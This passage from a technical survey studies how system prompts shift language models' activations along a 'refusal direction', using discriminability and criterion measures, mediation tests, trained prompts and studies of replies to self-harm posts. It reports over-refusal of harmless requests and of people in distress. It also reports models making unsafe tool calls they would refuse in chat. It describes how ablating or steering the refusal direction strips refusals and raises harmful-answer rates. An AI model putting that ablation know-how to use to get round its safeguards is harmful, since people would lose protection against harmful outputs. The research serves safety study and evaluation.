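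Two other limitations make the plots only suggestive. The two plotted components account for about 55% of the variation in Llama-2-Chat's activations but only 23% in Code Llama's, so a large part of some movements may not be visible. Zheng and colleagues checked the next four components and found no better separation. The more serious limitation is that they fitted the refusal direction to all the points, including those with safety prompts. If a prompt moves activations and also raises refusals, the fitted direction will tend to tilt toward that movement, even if the movement doesn't cause the refusals. A stricter test would estimate the direction without any system prompt and then measure the shift that a prompt produces.

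The choice of layer and token also matters. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers because these might only affect the first word of a refusal, while Zheng and colleagues read the last layer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that, in three models, activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the template grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Zheng and colleagues looked only at the last token of the input, so they could have missed an improvement in the recognition of harm a few tokens earlier.

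### Training a prompt to move requests both ways

Handwritten safety prompts can push both harmful and harmless requests toward refusal. Zheng and colleagues trained a prompt that pushes the two kinds of request apart. They directly adjusted the vectors that represent a safety prompt's tokens and left the model itself unchanged. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words.

The training used the 200 matched questions and the refusal regression, refitted on four principal components. Write $f(x)$ for the regression's log-odds of refusal at activation $x$, and let

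$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{new}}) - f(x_{\text{old}})$$

be the change in this score when the adjusted prompt replaces the original. Since $f$ is linear, $\Delta$ is the projection of the activation's movement onto the refusal direction, multiplied by a constant. Training minimized

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) \ \text{ for harmful questions}, \qquad -\log \sigma(-\Delta) \ \text{ for harmless ones},$$

which rewards moving harmful questions toward refusal and harmless questions away from it. The researchers added a similar term that keeps the two kinds of question distinguishable, and a penalty on movement outside the four components, so that the prompt wouldn't damage everything else the activation encodes.

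Starting from the Llama-2 prompt and averaging over the eight models, the training changed the results as follows:

| Measure | Llama-2 prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, AdvBench | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Refusals of new harmless questions | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The harmful requests came from two public benchmarks and had a different form from the training questions. Leaving out the refusal term removed most of the benefit, with compliance staying at 7.8% and 10.0%. Leaving out the penalty made the models less useful for everyday instructions. Their answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 52.6% of the time without the penalty and 63.5% with it, which was slightly more than under the original prompt.

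Zheng and colleagues trained three prompts for each of eight models, one from each starting text. When they looked up the nearest real token to each trained vector, 18 of the 24 prompts matched their starting text exactly. So two prompts can have almost identical vectors and still affect refusals very differently. This is a reason to measure a prompt's effect on activations rather than judge it by its wording, at least for trained prompts like these.

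The experiment also shows that a prompt does not have to move all requests in the same direction. Trained vectors can avoid this, though handwritten safety prompts may tend to do it. The experiment is less conclusive about whether the shift causes the change in refusals, because training could have altered other things that affect them. Settling that requires intervening on the shift itself.

### Refusal criterion and discriminability across many prompts

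Zheng and colleagues tested three safety prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested a much wider range of prompts but did not examine the models' internals. Each of their eight prompt families prioritized a different behavior: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, respecting the order of authority among instructions, distrusting quoted or retrieved text, offering safe partial help, or treating harmful text as material to analyze. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the third level added what to do in uncertain cases. With three wordings at each level, there were 72 system prompts.

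For the refusal analysis, ten open models answered 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth then asked whether the prompts changed how well refusals separated unsafe from safe requests (discriminability) or how readily the models refused overall. These are behavioral versions of the two explanations that Zheng and colleagues compared. Because discriminability here is measured from what a model does, a model could recognize harm well and still score poorly.

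Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated $d'$ and $c$ from the refusal rates on unsafe requests ($H$) and safe ones ($F$), with the same formulas as for the made-up prompts A and B. Those formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so they added half a refusal to each count and one to each total:

$$H = \frac{\text{unsafe requests refused} + 0.5}{\text{unsafe requests} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{safe requests refused} + 0.5}{\text{safe requests} + 1}.$$

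To compare the influence of different factors, they used partial eta squared. This takes the variation that the other factors in the analysis leave unexplained and gives the share of it that one factor accounts for. They ran the analysis on three versions of the data:

| Models and requests | Effect of prompt family on $c$ | Effect of prompt family on $d'$ | Effect of clarity on $c$ | Effect of clarity on $d'$ |
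|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| 10 open models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

In every version, prompt family affected the criterion more than it affected discriminability ($d'$). The largest difference in $d'$ that Gupta and Tanwisuth report was between 2.46 under Answer prompts and 2.25 under Evidence prompts. By comparison, a model's average $d'$ ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though those two models answered different sets of requests.

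Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, but had no significant effect on $d'$. Part of this drop could come from mentioning refusal more often rather than from clarity. The vague Answer prompts only instruct the model to be helpful, while the versions with a fallback instruct it to refuse or decline in some cases. Longer prompts in the Clarify, Evidence and Safe Help families add similar lines.

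The result for the three frontier models is less certain than for the rest because they answered so few requests. Of the 28 requests common to all 13 models, only eight were unsafe. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty responses that the provider had blocked. This is reasonable for studying what the model writes, but users experience a blocked request as a refusal too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on a set of difficult harmless requests, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier is separate from the model, so no direction inside the model could predict which requests it blocks.

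### Six response types and a small judge

Behind these figures is a judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the models under test. It saw each answer but not the request or the system prompt, so that it couldn't guess what the answer was supposed to look like. It sorted answers into six types:

- compliance, where the model does what the user asked
- refusal, where it declines without a concrete alternative
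- clarification, where it asks for information before acting
- safe help, where it limits the unsafe part and offers something else
- hierarchy preservation, where it keeps to a higher-priority instruction over a conflicting one
- source isolation, where it treats quoted or retrieved text as material and ignores commands inside it

The prompt families mostly moved answers toward the intended type. Clarifications made up 47.4% of answers under Clarify prompts, compared with 32.3% under the other families, and safe help made up 6.8% under Safe Help prompts, compared with 2.8% under the others. Only outright refusals count as refusals in $d'$ and $c$, so a prompt that turns refusals into clarifying questions raises the criterion, even though the model may be no more likely to do what the user asked.

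The judge also often mislabeled safe help. It agreed with a human rater on 18 of the 21 answers that the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. It labeled 15 of those 27 as compliance and six as refusals, so the refusal rates probably include some answers that declined one thing and offered another. This mislabeling would be most damaging if it varied with the system prompt, because it could then look like a change in the criterion. The rater checked only answers from the three frontier models, so the error rates for the ten open models are unknown.

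### If every request moves by the same amount

A simple model connects these behavioral results to activations. Suppose that each request has a position $s$ along the refusal direction and that the model refuses whenever $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The positions of unsafe requests follow a normal curve with mean $\mu_U$, those of safe requests follow one with a lower mean $\mu_S$, and both curves have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the refusal rates are

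$$H = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_U - t}{\sigma}\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_S - t}{\sigma}\right),$$

and putting these into the definitions of $d'$ and $c$ gives

$$d' = \frac{\mu_U - \mu_S}{\sigma}, \qquad c = \frac{t - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_U + \mu_S)}{\sigma}.$$

Discriminability is the distance between the two means, and the criterion is the distance from their midpoint up to the threshold, both in units of the standard deviation.

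Suppose that a system prompt adds the same amount $\delta$ to every request's position. Both means rise by $\delta$, so neither the distance between them nor $d'$ changes. The midpoint moves closer to the threshold, and $c$ falls by $\delta / \sigma$. A larger $\delta$ therefore makes the model refuse more requests without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's average criteria under Answer and Refuse prompts show what a shift of realistic size would do. Take $d' = 2.4$, which is close to their averages for the different prompt families. The refusal rates follow from

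$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

| | $c$ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prompts | 0.553 | $\Phi(0.647) \approx 74\%$ | $\Phi(-1.753) \approx 4.0\%$ |
| Refuse prompts | 0.302 | $\Phi(0.898) \approx 82\%$ | $\Phi(-1.502) \approx 6.7\%$ |

Moving every request by about a quarter of a standard deviation produces the whole difference. These rates illustrate the model and aren't measurements, because an average criterion across 13 models doesn't translate exactly into average refusal rates.

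The same movement raises refusals of unsafe requests by about 7 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by less than 3, because more of the unsafe requests lie close to the threshold. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on what share of requests are unsafe. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, the Refuse prompts would make the model refuse about 7 more unsafe requests and about 260 more safe ones out of every 10,000.

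### How well a uniform shift fits

Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are consistent with a uniform shift in activations, but they didn't measure activations, and a lower threshold for refusal would produce the same results. In the formulas, lowering the threshold $t$ by some amount has the same effect on $H$, $F$, $d'$ and $c$ as raising every position by that amount. A system prompt could leave each request's position along the refusal direction unchanged and make later layers trigger refusal at a lower value. The model's answers would be the same as under a uniform shift, but a forecast based on projection would predict no change.

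The shift may also differ between kinds of request. If unsafe requests move by $\delta_U$ and safe ones by $\delta_S$, then $d'$ rises by $(\delta_U - \delta_S)/\sigma$. Zheng and colleagues saw clearer movement toward refusal for harmful questions, which hints at such a difference, and they designed their trained prompts to create one. A forecast should therefore use separate measurements of the shift for harmful and harmless requests, since a single average would hide the difference.

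Zheng and colleagues' counts of answers offer a rough test that they didn't run themselves. Five of their eight models never refused a harmless question without a prompt, and Llama-2-Chat never answered a harmful one, so their baseline $d'$ cannot be pinned down. For Vicuna and Code Llama, one can calculate both quantities directly from the raw rates:

| Model | System prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
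|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | none | 97.05% | 0.25% | 4.70 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama-2 | 99.70% | 2.40% | 4.73 | −0.39 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Mistral | 99.90% | 2.20% | 5.10 | −0.54 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | short | 99.70% | 0.70% | 5.21 | −0.15 |
| Code Llama | none | 99.65% | 1.15% | 4.97 | −0.21 |
| Code Llama | Llama-2 | 99.95% | 5.25% | 4.91 | −0.83 |
| Code Llama | Mistral | 99.95% | 4.35% | 5.00 | −0.79 |

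Code Llama refused every harmful question under the short prompt, so that row is missing. Code Llama fits a uniform shift almost perfectly, with a large drop in $c$ and hardly any change in $d'$. Vicuna fits well under the Llama-2 prompt and less well under the other two. Mistral-Instruct v0.1 seems to fit even less well, with a $d'$ of 3.84 under the short prompt and 4.60 under the Llama-2 prompt. All of this is weak evidence, because the extreme rates depend on very few answers. Code Llama's 99.95% refusal rate reflects one compliant answer in 2,000, and Mistral-Instruct's two $d'$ values depend on 2 and 9 false refusals. The 20 answers to each question also aren't independent.

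These criteria also can't be compared with Gupta and Tanwisuth's. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that a criterion calculated from labeled examples depends on the mix of examples in the test set. Code Llama's criterion of −0.83 on very easy questions therefore doesn't show that it is more inclined to refuse in general than a model with a criterion of 0.302 on harder ones. Only changes in the criterion on a fixed set of requests are informative.

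Dong and colleagues also come closest to testing the uniform shift inside a model, though they studied a different decision, whether a model acts when the situation calls for it, for instance by calling an external tool. They fitted a classifier to predict a model's yes-or-no answers from its activations about 60% of the way through the layers. They then added the classifier's direction to the activations while the model worked on a separate tool-calling test. This shifts every example equally, as the simple model assumes. A lower criterion here means the model acts more readily. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and the share of examples on which the model called the tool rose from 37% to 55%.

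Discriminability stayed nearly constant in that experiment partly because the analysis included only steering strengths that kept $d'$ within 25% of its original value. Steering moved 11 of the 16 models significantly toward acting, and only four of those also passed both control tests. One test required the effect to be clearly larger than that of random directions of the same size, and the other required it to persist after removing the part of the direction that overlapped with directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement. In those four models, the direction for readiness to act is therefore largely distinct from the one for refusal.

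*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for refusal itself. Steering along refusal directions raised refusals of harmful and benign requests in parallel until both were close to their maximum, as an equal shift on every request should. But this shift came from steering, so the experiment leaves open whether a system prompt also shifts all requests equally. The safety prompt in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* made all three models safer but had varying effects on harmless questions. A uniform shift could raise false refusals by different amounts, since the models start at different distances from their refusal thresholds, but it could not lower false refusals while raising correct ones.

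## Whether the shift along the direction causes the change in refusal

A system prompt may raise the projection and the refusal rate together even if something else, such as a lower threshold in later layers, causes the extra refusals. To find out whether the shift in projection causes them, researchers have to change the projection and the prompt independently.

### Testing the route in both directions

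The projection mediates a prompt's effect if the prompt changes refusals by changing the projection. Ablation and steering show that editing the direction changes refusals, but not that a prompt changes them this way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes its own interventions as tests of whether refusal directions are relevant, not of causal mediation.

In a mediation test, researchers first measure how far the system prompt shifts the average projection onto the refusal direction. They then run the model without the prompt and add that shift to its activations, to see how much of the change in refusals the shift alone can produce. They also run the model with the prompt and cancel the shift, to see how much of the change disappears.

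Write $R(p, m)$ for the refusal rate, where $p$ is 1 if the prompt is present and 0 if it isn't, and $m$ is 1 if the projection is at its level with the prompt and 0 if it is at its level without it. Ordinary runs give $R(0,0)$ and $R(1,1)$, and the two interventions give the other combinations. The share of the prompt's effect that goes through the projection is then

$$\text{by imposing: } \frac{R(0,0) - R(0,1)}{R(0,0) - R(1,1)}, \qquad \text{by cancelling: } \frac{R(1,0) - R(1,1)}{R(0,0) - R(1,1)}.$$

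Both shares are 100% if the prompt acts only through the projection, and 0% if it doesn't act through the projection at all. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose a safety prompt raises the projection and also triggers a separate rule, and either is enough to make the model refuse. Imposing the shift then reproduces the whole effect, but cancelling it does nothing, because the rule still applies. If the model refuses only when both are present, imposing the shift does nothing and cancelling it removes the whole effect. A researcher who ran only one half of the test could reach opposite conclusions in these two cases.

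*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) studied models instructed to withhold an answer. The models never gave the answer, but a linear classifier could read it from their activations every time. Copying activations between runs showed a related asymmetry, in that releasing the answer took a more localized change than restoring the refusal.

Both interventions also need a control, since a large enough shift in any direction may disrupt a model. Researchers therefore repeat each intervention with a shift of the same size in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so this shift should barely change the projection.

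The simplest version adds or subtracts the same average shift for every request, although a prompt probably moves some requests further than others. One can instead restore each request's own projection:

$$x' = x_{\text{with}} + \left(\hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{without}} - \hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{with}}\right)\hat{r}$$

This leaves everything else the prompt did to the activation in place. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the same idea to study models that say they are being tested. It suppresses the neurons linked to such remarks while holding the component along the refusal direction fixed and letting the rest of the activation change. Any difference in refusals between this and suppressing the neurons alone then comes from the refusal component.

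### Guidance for replying to people in distress

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of the test on written guidance. They studied replies to posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusing to engage with such a post can be a failure, so the guidance was meant to reduce refusals, whereas most safety prompts are meant to increase them.

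The posts came from a Reddit support forum (1,504 posts) and two collections of social media posts, SH-Detection (1,500) and X-Sensitive (243). The baseline was a short instruction to give a kind, clear and helpful reply. The guidance replaced that instruction with a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, checking on the person's safety and connecting them with human help at three levels of concern.

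The guidance may not have been a system prompt. The published templates combine the guidance and the post into one text, with none of it marked as a system message. Chat models may treat instructions in a system message differently, so the results may not apply exactly to system prompts.

The judge, GPT-5-nano, counted explicit statements that the model couldn't help as refusals, along with replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy. Goel and colleagues report explicit refusals separately, and the two counts sometimes lead to different conclusions.

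They estimated a refusal direction as the difference in means between 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They ran the interventions on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused these posts most often. The direction passed the usual test in both models. On other harmful requests, Phi-4-mini refused 95% of the time before ablation and 12% after it, while Llama's refusal rate dropped from 87% to 2%. Ablating a random direction changed little.

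The direction also distinguished refused posts from answered ones. For explicit refusals, a randomly chosen refused post had a higher projection than a randomly chosen answered one 73–90% of the time in Phi-4-mini, depending on the collection, and 88–93% in Llama. Guidance lowered the projection by about 2 to 4 baseline standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama.

Refusals were still a minority of all replies (Phi-4-mini refused 21.5% of posts in the full Reddit collection), so each test set combined every post the model had refused at baseline with an equal number it had answered. Half of Phi-4-mini's original replies in its test set were therefore refusals, but when the researchers generated new baseline replies, only 35.3% were. They used the new rate for comparison so that refusals that disappeared by chance would not be attributed to the guidance. Because the test sets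 overrepresent refused posts, the rates below don't apply to ordinary posts.

### Phi-4-mini: a real route, but an uncertain share

On the Reddit posts, the four combinations gave these refusal rates in Phi-4-mini:

| | Projection at its baseline level | Projection at its guided level |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 35.3% | 15.2% |
| With guidance | 10.5% | 1.7% |

Guidance lowered refusals by 33.6 percentage points. Imposing the shift alone lowered them by 20.1 points, and cancelling it under guidance restored 8.8 points:

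$$\frac{35.3 - 15.2}{35.3 - 1.7} \approx 60\%, \qquad \frac{10.5 - 1.7}{35.3 - 1.7} \approx 26\%.$$

Random shifts of the same size gave 32.8% without guidance and 1.1% with it, so the effects were specific to the refusal direction. The shift along that direction therefore explains some of the drop in refusals, but the two halves give different results on whether it explains most of the drop.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring effects in percentage points. Refusals under guidance are close to zero, where a given movement along the direction changes few answers. If we assume a normal curve and a fixed threshold, we can convert each refusal rate into a position on the curve and compare movements in standard deviations. The shares are then about 37% from imposing the shift and 50% from cancelling it, which are closer together than the percentage-point shares and in the opposite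 order. These shares are rough because the guided rate of 1.7% represents only about 11 replies.

The other two collections gave much higher shares:

| Posts | Baseline | Shift imposed | Guidance | Shift cancelled | Share by imposing | Share by cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 35.3% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 10.5% | 60% | 26% |
| SH-Detection | 37.4% | 16.3% | 18.5% | 47.0% | 112% | 151% |
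| X-Sensitive | 39.9% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 52.9% | 84% | 171% |

On SH-Detection, the share exceeds 100% because cancelling the shift made the model refuse more often than it did without guidance, so the share can't be a literal portion of the effect. Guidance may lower refusals through the projection but raise them somewhat by another route, in which case cancelling the shift would leave only the increase. Or the intervention may have overcorrected, since Goel and colleagues measured the shift at the last token of the prompt but applied the correction at every token, including those where guidance might have moved the projection less.

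The random controls also affected refusals more here. Under guidance, adding a random shift lowered refusals from 18.5% to 6.5% on SH-Detection and from 21.7% to 13.8% on X-Sensitive. A shift along the refusal direction had the opposite effect, so the direction does influence refusals, but a shift of this size evidently changes more than the projection.

The guided condition also differed between collections. For Reddit, it added labels for each post's themes, such as loneliness or hopelessness, to the clinicians' protocol, so some of the 33.6-point drop came from the labels. On the full Reddit collection, Phi-4-mini refused 10.7% of posts with the protocol alone and 0.7% with both.

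Another weakness is that layer 16 was chosen partly based on refusals of these same posts. Goel and colleagues repeated the Reddit test at layer 21, which they had selected using only generic instructions. Imposing the shift lowered refusals from 35.3% to 18.7%, but a random shift also lowered them, to 24.0%, so about two thirds of the apparent effect was not specific to the refusal direction. The effect of cancelling the shift was more specific. Cancelling it raised refusals from 1.7% to 8.2%, compared with 2.0% for a random shift.

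### Llama-3.1-8B: cancelling the shift restores nothing

In Llama, imposing the shift lowered refusals in all three collections. Goel and colleagues say that random shifts had comparable effects, but this depends on which refusals one counts:

| Posts and measure | Baseline | Refusal-direction shift | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, any refusal | 34.0% | 14.9% | 31.7% |
| Reddit, explicit refusal | 18.6% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
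| SH-Detection, any refusal | 29.6% | 16.9% | 26.4% |
| SH-Detection, explicit refusal | 21.1% | 12.0% | 15.1% |
| X-Sensitive, any refusal | 39.1% | 23.9% | 30.4% |
| X-Sensitive, explicit refusal | 27.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |

Random shifts changed the number of explicit refusals nearly as much as shifts along the refusal direction did, especially on Reddit and X-Sensitive, but they changed the broader count much less. On Reddit, the random shift seems to have turned many explicit refusals into referrals or generic sympathy, while the shift along the refusal direction produced more replies that engaged with the post.

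Cancelling the shift gave a clearer result, because refusals did not rise. Under guidance, Llama refused 0.5% of the Reddit posts with or without the shift cancelled. In the other two collections, refusals fell slightly when the shift was cancelled, from 1.8% to 0.7% and from 3.3% to 1.1%. If guidance had worked only by lowering the projection at this layer, refusals should have returned to around 30–40%.

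Adding more of the direction could still make Llama refuse some posts under guidance. Goel and colleagues tested larger amounts on 200 posts from each collection. At the largest amount, Llama refused 23% of the Reddit posts, 31% of those from SH-Detection and 70% of those from X-Sensitive, while random shifts of the same size left refusals at 1.5% or less. Guidance seems to have made Llama need a much higher projection before refusing, and a forecast based on projection alone would miss this change.

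Another explanation is that later layers may have attended to the guidance and moved the projection again after the researchers cancelled the shift at layer 18. The projection would then still be part of what causes the change in refusal, though not in the way a single measurement at layer 18 suggests. Measuring the projection in later layers after the intervention would help distinguish this explanation from a higher threshold.

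*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) also found that the effect of an intervention depended on its starting point. Questioning a model lowered its projection onto a refused-minus-answered direction in 99 of 105 cases, and an explicit reaffirmation mostly, but not fully, reversed the drop. The same change to the activations restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases when applied after the reaffirmation, but in none when applied after the questioning alone, where the projection was lower. Adding a shift along the refusal direction after the questioning alone then restored refusal in 11 of 13 cases, compared with 1 of 13 for a random shift of equal size. Restoring part of the projection may therefore fail to restore refusal if the projection remains below the model's threshold for refusing.

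### Predicting an action is not the same as causing it

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, applied the cancelling half of the test to a different change of context. They gave five models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setting where the model could call tools, such as one that places a trade or changes a student's grade. The models often refused a request in chat but made an unsafe tool call when given the matching request in the tool setting.

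Compared with chat, the tool setting lowered the average projection in four of the five models. Within the tool setting, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call. If one picks a request that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first had the lower projection 76–86% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then restored each request's projection to its value in chat and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared:

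| Model | How often the lower projection marks the unsafe call | Unsafe calls that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 90% |
| Command-R-7B | 77% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 20% |

Prediction worked best in Llama, where restoring the projection helped least. Llama's average projection had barely fallen in the tool setting, so there was little to restore. A projection can therefore separate risky requests from safer ones without explaining why the model behaved differently when the context changed.

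When unsafe calls disappeared, it was usually because the model made no call at all. In Gemma, this was true of nearly all of them. At least 80% of the calls that models still made were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly affects whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. They caution that the missing part of the effect could lie in other layers, token positions or directions that their intervention didn't restore.

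In their study, adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced unsafe tool calls. Among requests that the models refused in chat, the share that led to unsafe tool calls fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. But they applied the restoration test only to the difference between chat and tools, so it remains unknown whether the reminders worked by raising the projection.

Another study of tool use supports a changed threshold more directly. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured activations along a harmful-minus-benign direction, which they estimated in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. The models still clearly represented harmfulness in the tool setting, but at the same measured level of harm they were less likely to refuse than in conversation.

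The change came mainly from showing the model the tools. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools changed refusal rates by −2.4 to +8.2 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across the eight models. So context can change how readily a signal of harm leads to refusal, but these results don't show that the wording of a system prompt commonly has this effect.

### Fewer refusals, but not always safer answers

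A forecast of refusals is useful for safety only if refusals are a reasonable guide to it. In Goel and colleagues' study, they often were not. A second judge checked each reply against 29 possible problems, such as missing signs of danger, giving inaccurate information or affirming harmful beliefs. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusals in every comparison but raised the share of replies with at least one problem in five of six:

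| Model and posts | Refusals, before and after ablation | Replies with a flagged problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 35.3% → 18.6% | 44.7% → 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, SH-Detection | 37.4% → 14.1% | 35.3% → 59.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, X-Sensitive | 39.9% → 10.1% | 26.8% → 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 34.0% → 0.3% | 48.2% → 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SH-Detection | 29.6% → 0.7% | 31.0% → 48.6% |
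| Llama-3.1-8B, X-Sensitive | 39.1% → 0.0% | 21.7% → 21.7% |

The researchers didn't test these shares for significance, but the average number of problems per reply rose significantly in the same five comparisons. After ablation, the models engaged with more people but named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often.

Guidance improved the replies even when the researchers cancelled the shift along the refusal direction. On SH-Detection, cancelling the shift raised Phi-4-mini's refusal rate to 47.0%, above its baseline of 37.4%. Yet only 9.6% of its replies had a flagged problem, compared with 35.3% at baseline, and 96.6% named the risk. On Reddit, with the shift cancelled, 3.7% had a flagged problem, compared with 44.7% at baseline. Much of the improvement in the replies therefore didn't depend on the shift.

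In the same study, Llama refused 1.2% of posts in the full Reddit collection when its prompt included only the labels, and 1.4% when it included only the clinicians' protocol. But the share of replies with a flagged problem was 71.8% with the labels and 2.6% with the protocol. Even a perfect forecast of refusal rates would have shown almost no difference between the two prompts.

The size of that gap depends partly on what the judge looked for. The protocol tells the model to address immediate danger and point to suitable support, and failing to do so counts as a problem. The judge was also a small language model, and Goel and colleagues did not measure whether people in distress found the replies helpful. Even with these limitations, the two similar refusal rates probably don't indicate similar safety.

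Refusal and safety are more closely linked for plainly harmful requests, but even there Arditi and colleagues found answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. Forecasting harmful answers therefore requires a measure of harmful answers, not just the rate of non-refusals.

### System prompts after the direction is gone

An earlier result raises a different problem for mediation. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from two models and measured how often each gave harmful answers under 12 system settings, ranging from no system prompt to detailed instructions about ethics and safety.

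| Model with the direction removed | Average harmful-answer rate | Standard deviation across the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 30.0% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen 7B | 76.7% | 5.9 points |

Removing the direction set the projection to zero at every layer and token in every setting, so the projection couldn't have predicted any of the differences in Llama-2. Something other than movement along this direction made the altered model more or less likely to answer.

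Llama-2's large spread may come mostly from whether there was any system text, rather than from differences between the written prompts. Two of the 12 settings had no system text, one with no system prompt and one with an empty one. In a separate test on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests with no system prompt and 22.6% with its default one. If the empty setting behaved like no prompt and both gave 79.9%, the other ten would average about 20%, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 points. A projection of zero could not have predicted the difference between having system text and having none either.

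The content of the default prompt does not seem to explain the difference between the models either. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama-2 prompt to the altered Qwen 7B, its harmful-answer rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. They suggest that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system instructions in general.

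A model without its refusal direction may not show how the intact model works. Once the direction is removed, system instructions might affect refusal through parts of the network that normally contribute little. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously, since ablation evidently had effects that simple subtraction would not predict. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 94% in Qwen3-14B and from 66% to 100% in Gemma-3-27B, although removing a random direction changed little.

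Those two directions also failed Arditi and colleagues' check that ablation leaves a model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests nearly unchanged. The Llama-2 7B direction passed, so general damage is a less convincing explanation for that model. But the check used only harmless requests, so it can't rule out that the ablated model handled harmful ones in a new way.

The Llama-3.1-8B result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because cancelling a measured shift is a much smaller intervention than removing the direction at every layer. Guidance still kept refusals near zero after this cancellation. The appendix result and the cancellation test used different models and kinds of text, but in both, instructions affected refusals in ways the measured projection did not capture.

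## How to forecast an untested system prompt from its projection

A system prompt's projection could predict its effect on refusals even if the projection carries only part of that effect, provided that projection and refusal rate are related in the same way for new prompts as for those already tested. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested this by predicting refusal rates from projections for system prompts left out of the fit. Goel and colleagues showed that projection helps rank which posts a model refuses under one baseline prompt, which is a different task. A forecast would have to combine steps that researchers have so far used separately.

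### The procedure

1. Fix a set of harmful and harmless requests, and use the same set with every system prompt. Include plenty of borderline requests, since those are the ones where a prompt can change the answer.
2. Estimate a refusal direction from other requests, and check by ablation and steering that it affects refusals in this particular model.
3. Run each system prompt in the fitting set with each request. Record the projection at one fixed layer and at the last token of the template, before the model writes anything.
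4. Let the model answer each request several times, count the refusals, and fit a logistic curve that gives the probability of refusal at each projection.
5. Run the new system prompt with the same requests and record the projections, without generating answers. Convert each projection into a probability with the curve, then average the probabilities separately over harmful and harmless requests.
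6. Repeat the fit with a whole family of system prompts left out, forecast that family, and compare the forecast with what the model actually did.

The second step needs a direction that tracks refusal, not just harm. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a linear classifier to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested it on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. The classifier grouped these with the harmful requests, but one that tracked refusal should have grouped them with the harmless ones. A forecast based on this classifier would predict refusals for requests that the model answers.

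Raw projections also have no natural scale. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing false refusals of emotional messages, divides each projection by the standard deviation of projections over regular requests. A forecast can do the same and also set a zero point:

$$m = \frac{\hat{r} \cdot x - \mu_0}{s_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $s_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projection over the fixed requests with no system prompt. They have to stay the same for every system prompt, because recalculating the mean for each one would subtract the shift being measured.

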